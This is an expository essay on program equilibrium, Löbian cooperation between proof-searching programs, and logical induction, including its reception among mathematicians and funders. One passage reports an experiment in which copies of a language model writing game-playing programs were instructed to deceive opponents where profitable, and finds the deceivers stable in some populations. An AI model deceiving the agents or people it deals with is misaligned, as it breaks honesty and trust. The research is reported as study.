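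Two people may adopt different robust programs. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) uses Löb's theorem to determine whether those programs will still cooperate. Let $E$ be "the grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot" and let $F$ be "FairBot cooperates with the grounded FairBot".

1. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box E \to F$, because FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent does.
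2. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash F \to E$, because the grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash \Box E \to E$, from lines 1 and 2.
4. $\mathrm{PA} \vdash E$, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of $E$ and cooperates, so both players do.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore changed PrudentBot to require only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least $\theta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two programs cooperate if $\theta$ is at most 0.9. If $\theta$ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the grounded FairBot cooperates with probability only 0.1.

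The note also covers CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". With $\varepsilon$ and $\theta$ in the right range, any two of the four programs cooperate with each other, whereas CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Separately designed programs can therefore cooperate without their designers first agreeing on whether to use proof or simulation.

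### How far simulation goes

The grounded FairBot fails when there are more than two players. If each program must simulate two opponents, then with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each simulation starts 1.8 more on average. The probability $h$ that the process ever ends satisfies $h = 0.1 + 0.9h^2$. The relevant solution is 1/9, so the programs run forever with probability 8/9.

Cooper and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, repaired this. Their program first draws a random number that sets how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already happened. It then simulates the other programs, giving them random numbers that put them in earlier rounds. Each simulation is therefore closer to the start than the program running it, so the process ends. If all the programs can read the same sequence of random numbers, this method recovers almost all of Tennenholtz's theorem, supporting any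 payoffs that leave every player strictly above their floor. It also lets the players coordinate their random choices.

The method falls short without shared random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show why with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers together enforce a split of 9 each, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

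Suppose a pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4 and shows the same move in all of an opponent's simulations of it in a given run. Each opponent then independently catches the defection with probability at most 3/4, so both hire lawyers only 9 times in 16. The cheat earns 10.75 on average, which is more than 10. If the others punish by defecting instead, the cheat still earns about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues then proved a general result that, without shared random numbers, no programs that learn about each other only by simulation can make all three pirates reliably cooperate in equilibrium, provided they cannot punish an opponent by refusing to halt. Tennenholtz's programs can achieve this cooperation because they compare program texts.

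Cooper and colleagues cite Löbian programs as an earlier way to achieve robustness, but they use simulation instead. They argue that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible, but anyone with a copy can run it. That seems right for the systems people now build, and it is the main reason to expect simulation to see more practical use than proof.

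*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a rough research note, describes how MIRI's researchers also moved from agents that search for proofs to agents that make probabilistic predictions. The new agents partly avoided the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for an agent trying to trust itself. But they also lost what the note calls "Lobian handshakes", and the obvious replacement for FairBot was not a best response to itself.

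### Institutions that can read each other's rules

Critch and colleagues, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, propose applying the same proofs to institutions by treating institutions as programs. They observe that companies can read each other's bylaws much as programs can read each other's source code.

Critch and colleagues mainly warn that intuition misleads people about such encounters. They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot, the bounded FairBot, does against its own copy. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed that the program would fail to find a proof within its search limit and would defect. In fact it cooperates when that limit is large enough, while two CupodBots, which cooperate by default, defect against each other. The researchers conclude that institutions about to open themselves to inspection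 should first adopt DupocBot's attitude, because two organizations that cooperate only because they don't understand each other could stop cooperating once they understand each other.

One paper even includes a draft "cooperative affidavit" for two institutions that each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. The institutions inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, attach the records, and sign a prediction that both will cooperate. Members of both read the prediction and the records, conclude that the other side will cooperate, and therefore cooperate, which makes the prediction true. The affidavit is not a contract and adds no penalties. The bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that some circular arguments of this type are valid for reasoners with limited resources.

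Cooperation does not require certainty either. In a probabilistic version, each program cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least $q$. The probability that both cooperate is then at least $2q - 1$, which is 90% when $q$ is 95%.

Going from programs to institutions is still a large step. Löb's theorem applies to reasoners who can represent their own derivations and the effort needed to find them, and Critch and colleagues argue only that highly general reasoners might meet this condition. The affidavit also has a simpler structure than the known proof, which relies on a specially built self-referring sentence. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a proof closer to the affidavit exists, and list finding one as their first open problem. Better logic would not solve the further problem that a company, unlike a submitted program, can change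 before it acts, for example by replacing its managers the day after an inspection.

Critch and colleagues also connect Löb's theorem to self-fulfilling prophecies in social science, including stereotypes, teachers' expectations of pupils, and currency crises. Economists have long studied such crises with models of repeated interaction or assumed equilibria. The theorem might explain how a prophecy could fulfil itself in a single encounter, but Critch and colleagues propose this as a topic for research and do not model an actual crisis.

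### Players that learn

For most of this history, people wrote the programs by hand. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium (2022)* identifies only one earlier published study of machine learning in program equilibrium, by Adrian Hutter in 2020. Hutter gave the programs the structure that Oesterheld had proposed, without proof search, and left only a few parameters to be learned.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) of the University of Washington tested how well language models write whole programs. They first checked whether models understand strategies written as code, asking whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It still scored 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with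 a meaningless string, so it was not just recognizing famous strategies by their names. The models tested are now well behind the best available.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each match lasted ten stages, and between stages each copy could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some copies were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where that helped. Every pairing was run ten times in each of two games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

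The honest players lost only a moderate amount to the others. To see which type would last, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which more successful types become more common. In the coin game, the plain payoff-maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest players and populations of deceivers were both stable.

This is weak evidence about program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense. Both games had many rounds, so a program could reward and punish its opponent based on past moves without reading any code, and many did. Code-reading during play was most common in the first stage and then dropped sharply, and in the prisoner's dilemma the models settled on simple variants of tit for tat. The population test also compared only three sets of instructions, whereas program equilibrium requires that no player could do better by switching to any other program.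 Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite proof-based cooperation as related work, but their players did not use formal proofs.

In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replaced programs with numbers that a learning algorithm can adjust. In their simplest model, player $i$ cooperates with a probability that rises with $\theta_i + \gamma\theta_j$, where $\theta_i$ is the player's own parameter, $\theta_j$ is the opponent's, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly each player responds to the other. Each player adjusts its parameter in whatever direction raises its own payoff. If the parameters start near zero, the players move toward cooperation when $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the payoffs.

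For the prisoner's dilemma used here, the threshold is 1/3, because a player loses 1 for each unit of extra cooperation and gains $3\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the opponent's response. The same calculation explains Oesterheld's limit on $\varepsilon$. The grounded FairBot responds with strength $1 - \varepsilon$, which is at least 1/3 when $\varepsilon$ is at most 2/3. In both cases, cooperation depends on how strongly the other player reciprocates, not on whether proof, simulation or a fixed formula produces the response.

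Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how strongly to respond. When the response strength started at zero, the players did not reliably discover cooperation. Todorov and colleagues mention Löb's theorem only as background, as an example of the symbolic methods they depart from.

Only Duclaux and colleagues' recent experiments include players that search for proofs. They gave each program a partial description of its opponent and found that full cooperation became possible once the description was informative enough. For example, when programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, the threshold was 0.48 on a scale from no information to full information. Every simulated population at or above that threshold ended up cooperating.

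With full information, DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium of the main set of eight programs. This shows its value among those eight, but the set did not include CliqueBot or the grounded FairBot, each of which can also sustain cooperation with a copy of itself.

### Whether any of this was unplanned

Barasz and colleagues foresaw the use in game theory. Their subtitle contains the words "program equilibrium", and they presented FairBot as a way to fix the brittleness of earlier solutions. LaVictoire, announcing the paper, traced it to ideas about decision theory and a MIRI workshop in April 2013, so their motives were broader than game theory. But game theorists had already posed the problem they solved. The work on institutions comes closest to an unplanned use, though Kalai and his colleagues had already applied program games to contracts.

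The people who used Löb's theorem had ties to alignment research. Critch proved the bounded theorem while at MIRI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, supported Oesterheld's doctorate, and Duclaux and colleagues received funding from the UK AI Security Institute's programme.

Even the work that avoided Löb's theorem came largely from the AI safety community. Cooper began her project at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and she and her colleagues received funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures and a fund of Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation also partly funded Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, as did the Foresight Institute, Sony and a university programme backed by Amazon and NVIDIA. Todorov and his coauthors list affiliations with Safe AI Netherlands and the University of Groningen.

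*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form (2017)* links program equilibrium to smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which can inspect each other's code. But the programs it discusses are Tennenholtz's, which punish any program whose text differs from their own. Economists, lawyers or logicians may have used Löbian cooperation, but the papers described here give no example.

The formalism is most clearly needed when the question is already about proofs. Löb's theorem is necessary for Oesterheld's result that FairBot cooperates with its grounded version, and for Critch and colleagues' result that two CupodBots defect. But the original problem, robust cooperation between programs with different code, has a solution that a student could check in an afternoon. Someone who only wants programs to cooperate can therefore do without the theorem, though it isn't redundant, because the simpler solution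 lacks FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

Specialists built on the work in the sense that they took up its problem and looked for a better answer. Oesterheld published in *Theory and Decision*, and Cooper and colleagues at AAAI, one of the main AI conferences. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research, still treats proof and simulation as two live approaches. Löbian cooperation succeeded in helping to make robustness a standard aim in the study of program games, but that was its original goal.

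## Logical induction: a market that prices unproved mathematical statements

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof, but a mathematician choosing which conjecture to work on, or a programmer guessing what a long computation will output, has to decide without one. Probability is the natural tool for such decisions, but ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every provable statement, even if nobody has proved it yet.

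### The problem of logical omniscience

Suppose a computer is about to print either "odd" or "even", and you know its program. You might be unsure of the output because the program depends on a coin toss you didn't see, or because it works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd and you haven't done the calculation. You could work out the digit just by thinking, whereas you would need an observation to learn how the coin landed.

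Probability theory works well for a coin toss but fails for an uncomputed digit of π. One of its laws is that if $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$. Let $A$ be "1 + 1 = 2" and $B$ be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If $B$ is true, then $A$ implies it, because in logic anything implies a true statement of arithmetic. Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of $B$ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If $B$ is false, the same argument applies to "not $B$", so $B$ must have probability 0. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and I. J. Good had recognized it by 1950.

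Several people have suggested suspending the law until somebody proves that $A$ implies $B$, but that doesn't determine what probability $B$ should have in the meantime.

The usual defence of the laws of probability is the Dutch book argument. If your probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can offer you a set of bets that each look fair to you but together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a digit of π can also do this to anyone who doesn't, and not knowing the digit is hardly irrational. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Ellery Eells in 1990 asked for a weaker version of the argument. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) supplied one by limiting the bookmaker's computing time. All five authors were at MIRI.

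### Prices, proofs and traders

"Logical Induction" describes an imaginary stock market with a share for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic. A share of a sentence $\varphi$ is worth \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of \$0.75 represents a probability of 75%. The market is a computable sequence $\mathbb{P}_1, \mathbb{P}_2, \ldots$, where $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ is the price of $\varphi$ on day $n$.

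A separate program, the deductive process, publishes proved sentences. $D_n$ is the finite set of sentences it has published by day $n$. For example, $D_n$ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most $n$ characters.

A trader is a program that issues orders to buy and sell shares each day. The size of an order can depend on prices up to and including that day's, and every order goes through at the listed price. Garrabrant and colleagues consider only efficient traders, which run in polynomial time, meaning that their computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

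*Logical Induction* gives an example of a day's trading. The third sentence in the example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | \$0.90 | buy 4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | \$0.05 | sell 3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | \$0.98 | sell 1 |

The trader pays \$3.60 and receives \$1.13, so it spends \$2.47. Once the deductive process has published "1 + 1 = 2", the trader's holdings are worth \$3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true and \$4 if it is false. It has made at least 53 cents either way.

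This way of valuing holdings also works for shares that never pay out. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents, and the deductive process then publishes "$\varphi$ or $\psi$". The trader has spent \$5, and the shares are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world, even if neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ is ever proved.

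A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it risks a bounded amount for an unbounded profit. The logical induction criterion is then a single condition:

> No efficient trader exploits the market.

A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. A trader whose strategy can't be computed efficiently may still exploit it, just as a bookmaker with unlimited time could exploit any person.

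### A bet on the digits of π

Claims about the digits of π show how the criterion forces prices to be sensible. An efficient trader can compute the $n$th digit in polynomial time, so prices for claims about that digit must approach 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the digit at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute these digits in practice. Let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence "the digit of π at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7".

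Suppose the market prices $\varphi_n$ at 0.5 on day $n$, perhaps because the sentence must be either true or false. A simple trader sells one share for 50 cents. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, the trader pays out \$1 one time in ten, so it makes 40 cents per share on average.

However, if the trader sold a share every day, its possible losses would grow without limit, and it would not count as exploiting the market. The deductive process takes a very long time to settle each sentence, and until then there is a plausible world in which every unsettled $\varphi_n$ is true. The trader therefore sells one share, waits until the deductive process has settled that sentence, and then sells another. The wait may be enormous, but if the price is 0.5 on infinitely many days, the trader can always make another sale, so its profit has no upper limit.

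The same strategy makes 20 cents per share at a price of 0.3 and one cent at 0.11. If the price is 0.08, a trader that buys makes two cents. The price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ therefore cannot stay any fixed distance from 0.1, and

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \to 0.1.$$

This assumes that no efficient method, including one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence of these digits in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. If such a method existed, a trader could use it, and the prices would have to reflect that pattern too.

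### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market can meet this criterion. They construct an algorithm that simulates the traders and sets each day's prices in anticipation of their orders.

1. List the traders. No program can recognize every polynomial-time program, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program when it reaches the time limit its polynomial gives. Every efficient trader appears somewhere in this list. On day $n$ only the first $n$ traders are active.
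2. Cap their losses. For each trader $k$ and each whole number $b$, the algorithm makes a copy, $B^{b,k}$, that can never lose more than $b$ dollars in any plausible world. It does this by shrinking any order that could break the limit. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so for some $b$ the limit never affects it.
3. Combine the copies into one large trader, whose order on day $n$ is

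$$F_n = \sum_{k}\sum_{b} 2^{-k-b}\, B^{b,k}_n.$$

4. Find prices at which this combined trader gains almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The weights $2^{-k-b}$ limit the copies' combined losses to at most $\sum_k\sum_b b\,2^{-k-b} = 2$ dollars. If any single trader had unlimited profits, the others' losses could not cancel them, so the combined trader would exploit the market too. Preventing the combined trader from exploiting the market therefore prevents every single trader from doing so.

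The last step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Given any set of prices, an adjustment rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping the price between 0 and 1. If this rule is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at \$1 or sells it at \$0, so it cannot profit.

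The exact prices may be irrational, and a program can't write those out in full. The algorithm instead searches through rational prices until it finds some at which the combined trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$. The trader's total gain over all days is then less than \$1, so neither it nor any efficient trader exploits the market.

A toy market with two traders shows how this moves the price of the π sentences from 0.5 to 0.1. Ignore the wait for bets to settle. At price $p$, a sceptic orders $0.1 - p$ shares, which means it sells when the price is above 0.1, and an optimist orders $0.9 - p$. Their orders cancel at a price of 0.5, where the optimist buys 0.4 shares from the sceptic. The optimist has paid 50 cents a share for something worth 10 cents on average, so it keeps losing money until the cap begins to shrink its orders. When they are a tenth of their original size,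 the orders cancel at

$$(0.1 - p) + 0.1\,(0.9 - p) = 0, \qquad p \approx 0.17.$$

When the optimist has nothing left, the price is 0.1.

### Why traders must respond continuously

Brouwer's theorem applies only if a small change in price produces a small change in a trader's orders. Without that requirement, the market would run into a version of the liar paradox. Arithmetic can express a sentence $\chi$ equivalent to "the price of $\chi$ today is below 0.5", by the same technique that produced the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem. If the price is below 0.5, $\chi$ is true and a share is worth \$1; otherwise $\chi$ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought a share whenever the price was below 0.5 and sold one otherwise would profit every day, whatever the price.

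A continuous trader can't switch so suddenly. If it buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51, there must be a price in between at which it does neither. In effect, it can respond to prices only with limited precision. The algorithm can choose a price so close to 0.5 that the trader can't take advantage of which side of 0.5 the price is on.

### The main theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues derive several dozen results from the criterion, mostly by describing a trader that would exploit any market that violated the result. These results hold for every logical inductor, not just the one their algorithm produces. We assume throughout that the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent and that the process eventually publishes enough to settle every statement the axioms can prove or refute.

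Every price converges, so the limit

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$$

exists for every sentence. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price and repeat this forever.

The limiting prices are also coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability. Provable sentences have a limiting price of 1 and refutable ones a limiting price of 0. If two sentences can't both be true, the price of "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is the sum of their prices:

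$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi \vee \psi) = \mathbb{P}_\infty(\varphi) + \mathbb{P}_\infty(\psi).$$

If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence instead fell toward 0, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5 and so on. The trader would spend no more than \$1 in total, but there would always be a plausible world in which all its shares paid out.

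Limits alone are not much of an achievement. A program could price everything at 0 and change the price to 1 whenever a proof appeared. What distinguishes logical inductors is that their prices can be right long before the proofs arrive. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$, then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \to 1,$$

however long the proofs are. Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers all inputs at once. To prove that it does so on input $n$, one might have to run it for longer than the age of the universe. It takes almost no time to write down the claim, however, so its price on day $n$ approaches 1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who, in their telling, checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest.

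The outcome for two bounded PrudentBots depended on whether there was a short enough proof that a formal system has no contradiction up to a certain length. A logical inductor doesn't need such a proof. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price the inductor assigns on day $n$ to "there is no contradiction of length up to $f(n)$" approaches 1 as $n$ increases. But the price of the statement that the system is consistent stays below 1 even in the limit, because the system can't prove it.

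The prices are also calibrated. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences that the axioms can settle, and let $w_i$ be 1 if the price of $\varphi_i$ on day $i$ is between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. (The actual theorem smooths the edges of this range.) If there are infinitely many such days and the fraction of these sentences that are true converges, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i \cdot [\varphi_i \text{ is provable}]}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} \in [a,b].$$

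Among sentences priced at about 0.8, about 80% are true in the long run, but the fraction need not converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block repeats one claim, that a certain distant digit of π is even, using a new digit each time. A price of 0.5 is right for every sentence. But each block is much longer than all the earlier blocks together, so by the end of a block whose claim is true, most of the sentences priced at 0.5 have been true. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the fraction keeps returning close to the right range.

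Because the market is itself a computation, there are also sentences about its prices, and the prices of these become accurate. For any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n$ that shrink to 0, there are errors $\varepsilon_n$ that also shrink to 0 such that

$$\text{if } a + \delta_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b - \delta_n, \text{ then } \mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}a < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b\text{”}) > 1 - \varepsilon_n.$$

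If the price of $\varphi_n$ is clearly outside the range, the price of the quoted sentence is below $\varepsilon_n$. For liar sentences of the form "my price on day $n$ is below $p$", the price on day $n$ approaches $p$ as $n$ grows.

There is a similar result about future prices, and it bears on MIRI's question of how a machine could trust its successor. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, contrast it with the principle $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, which Löb's theorem puts out of reach for any sentence that a system like Peano arithmetic doesn't already prove. A logical inductor instead satisfies something close to

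$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p.$$

Conditional on its later probability for $\varphi$ being above 95%, a logical inductor would now give $\varphi$ a probability of about 95% or more. The exact theorem blurs the later price slightly, because the unblurred version fails for liar sentences. The theorem gets around the obstacle only for later prices of the same market, so a successor with a different design would need another argument.

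### Admitted limits

None of these theorems gives a limit on how long anyone would have to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute such a limit for a logical inductor over a system like Peano arithmetic. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin $\varepsilon$ and name a day after which the price would stay above $1 - \varepsilon$ if the sentence were provable. One could then decide whether a sentence was provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, checking for smaller and smaller margins whether the price was ever too low after the named day. If the sentence had no proof, its limiting price would be below 1, so the check would eventually find a price that was too low. But no program can decide provability in general, so no program can compute these days.

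The criterion also gives no guarantee that the prices on any particular day are any good. The market would still be a logical inductor if someone set every price to 0 on day 23, or replaced all the prices for the first billion days. The algorithm is far too slow to run for long, since it simulates an ever-growing list of traders and finds prices by brute-force search.

The algorithm also has no way to prioritize particular sentences. A mathematician interested in Goldbach's conjecture, for example, could not make it spend more time on related ones. This makes it a poor model of an agent that must reach a decision with limited time.

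Logical induction also leaves open MIRI's problem of how an agent should judge actions it will not take, which requires reasoning about what would follow from a false statement. Before 1994, mathematicians could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A logical inductor might give reasonable answers to such questions before a proof is found, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee it. In the limit, the inductor assigns the false statement probability 0, and probabilities conditional on it may be meaningless.

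"Logical Induction" compares its algorithm with 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, many of them proposed by philosophers and logicians since 1950. The algorithm has 12 of them. It was designed to have only two, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and the other ten followed. This is the paper's main evidence that its criterion captures part of good reasoning. The evidence is fairly strong because other people had chosen most of the properties for their own reasons, but it would be stronger if the properties held at a useful speed. One of the five missing properties is becoming certain of a true general law as confirmed examples accumulate, which no computable method with coherent limits can do.

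### What the paper was for

"Logical inductors are not intended for practical use," Garrabrant and colleagues write. They compare their work with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run but whose basic idea, rewarding accurate experts and penalizing complicated ones, is common in statistics and machine learning. They mainly wanted to help AI researchers relate practical systems, particularly those that reason about programs or themselves, to an ideal known to behave well.

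"Logical Induction" also predicted uses in other fields. It suggested that logical inductors could already be a "drop-in replacement" for the all-knowing reasoners in existing models, such as those in game theory and economics. In metamathematics, the study of what formal systems can and cannot prove, the paper expected new research on which reasoning systems can trust themselves, and in what sense. Later work on self-trust would therefore fulfil a fairly specific prediction. The paper named no specific problem in game theory or economics, so solving one could still count as an unplanned use.

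## How mathematicians, logicians and philosophers received logical induction

Logical induction addressed a problem in logic and philosophy, so logicians and philosophers were best placed to judge it. Garrabrant and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint in September 2016 and were still revising it in December 2020. Nine days after the first version, they also posted it to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive for complexity theorists. No other report in the archive has the keyword "logical uncertainty", so complexity theorists don't seem to have taken up the term, though they may study the subject under other names.

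In 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues published a fifteen-page version of "Logical Induction" in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge for logicians, economists, philosophers and computer scientists. The full paper seems never to have appeared in a journal, although a MIRI employee wrote in 2016 that it was being submitted to some. MIRI's list of publications gives a journal reference for Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem but only the preprint for "Logical Induction". A 2024 copy of co-author Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's record in dblp, a computer science bibliography, includes the preprints and the conference paper but no journal article.

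The conference's referees therefore probably judged the short version, not the full set of proofs. Journal review would not have guaranteed that the proofs were correct, since a journal's referees missed the gap in Critch's theorem. But logicians who follow their field mainly through journals may never have come across the paper.

### The discussion at the n-Category Café

Mathematicians heard about logical induction early. MIRI (2016) reported in a newsletter that two well-known blogs had discussed the paper on it: Shtetl-Optimized, by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, and the n-Category Café, where mathematicians, physicists and philosophers write.

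In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, posted at the Café, Yuan (2016) pointed out that mathematicians already assign probabilities to statements that are either true or false. For example, before trying any divisors, they will say that a large number $N$ has about a $1/\ln N$ chance of being prime, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near $10^{100}$. Yuan hoped the paper would get more attention from mathematicians. He also speculated that it might clarify informal probabilistic arguments about conjectures, such as Kent Boklan and John Conway's argument that there are no Fermat primes beyond those already known.

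The most substantial objection in the comments under Yuan's post came from David Corfield, who had written a chapter on probability in mathematics in a 2003 book. He gave an example of the reasoning that interested him. Suppose you have worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off. It gives the right answer for a cylinder, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend then points out that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, but you didn't know that your formula would produce it. A correct formula is certain to pass this test. If you had given a probability of 10% to the formula being wrong and passing anyway, your confidence should rise to

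$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 83\%.$$

Corfield noticed that Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm cannot concentrate on a chosen conjecture, and concluded that "we are to expect very little on this front". Yet he thought one of the most interesting questions in the area was what gives a mathematician good reason to believe a conjecture.

Mike Shulman, another commenter, did not see the connection. He said an algorithm that can't be told where to look for evidence might still weigh the evidence properly when it finds some. He added that if no algorithm could be directed this way, that would be interesting in itself, because it would suggest that nobody can tell in advance which mathematical statements bear on each other.

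Corfield replied that the hunches he cared about rest on analogy. For example, Leonhard Euler found the sum of the reciprocals of the squares by treating $\sin x / x$ as if it were a polynomial, more than a century before a theorem justified doing so. The question is what about the function made Euler expect this to work.

Shulman then asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies, and Benson-Tilsen answered that in one sense it could. Suppose an efficient program can write out two sequences of hard statements, $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ about one kind of object and $\psi_1, \psi_2, \ldots$ about another, and that $\varphi_n$ and $\psi_n$ are usually both true or both false. The prices of $\varphi_n$ and $\psi_n$ on day $n$ will become close, unless the market has found a better way to predict $\varphi_n$ than copying the price of $\psi_n$. If the prices stayed apart for no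 good reason, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper statement and selling the more expensive one.

Shulman doubted that many of the analogies mathematicians use could be written as two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed but gave a more general argument. If mathematicians have a mental procedure for making good guesses, an efficient program could presumably use it to trade. A logical inductor's prices would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

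These replies don't answer Corfield. Euler had one function and one analogy, whereas the theorem about matching lists concerns infinite sequences and holds only in the limit. The argument about mental procedures shows that a logical inductor would eventually do as well as a good mathematician, but it doesn't explain what the mathematician's reasons are or why they are good. Yuan accepted part of this in the thread, saying that how mathematicians actually use analogy was probably a question for cognitive science, while the paper was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. This division is sensible, but it leaves a philosopher who studies real mathematical practice with little to use.

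Two other well-known mathematicians, Terence Tao and John Baez, joined the thread but did not discuss the paper's theorems. Tao mentioned a different proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, which he said did not yet have much of a rigorous framework. Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, the study of decision makers for whom thinking takes time and effort. Nate Soares replied that he was "pretty hopeful" that logical induction would lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, and he listed open questions in game theory and decision theory. The thread ended after nine days and 25 comments.

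### One very positive review

That autumn, a critic of MIRI complained that the bloggers who had praised the paper were former staff or people already within MIRI's sphere of influence. A MIRI employee replied that, as far as he knew, MIRI had never worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms.

A more independent opinion came through Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. Its earlier evaluation of MIRI had been unenthusiastic. Soares (2016) reports in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them external, had assessed three other MIRI papers for that evaluation. Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI \$500,000, but expressed strong reservations about its research and said the technical quality was difficult to judge.

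In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI \$3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. One of its two main reasons was a "very positive review" of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in machine learning, and said it had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research because of its advisers' opinions on balance.

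The review is good evidence that a capable outsider found the mathematics impressive. But it was one person's opinion, the reasoning behind it is not public, and the reviewer was an expert in machine learning, not in logic or the philosophy of probability. Interest within AI safety is easier to document. In February 2018, for example, Adrià Garriga Alonso gave a talk at Cambridge's engineering department on the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, in a series called Engineering Safe AI.

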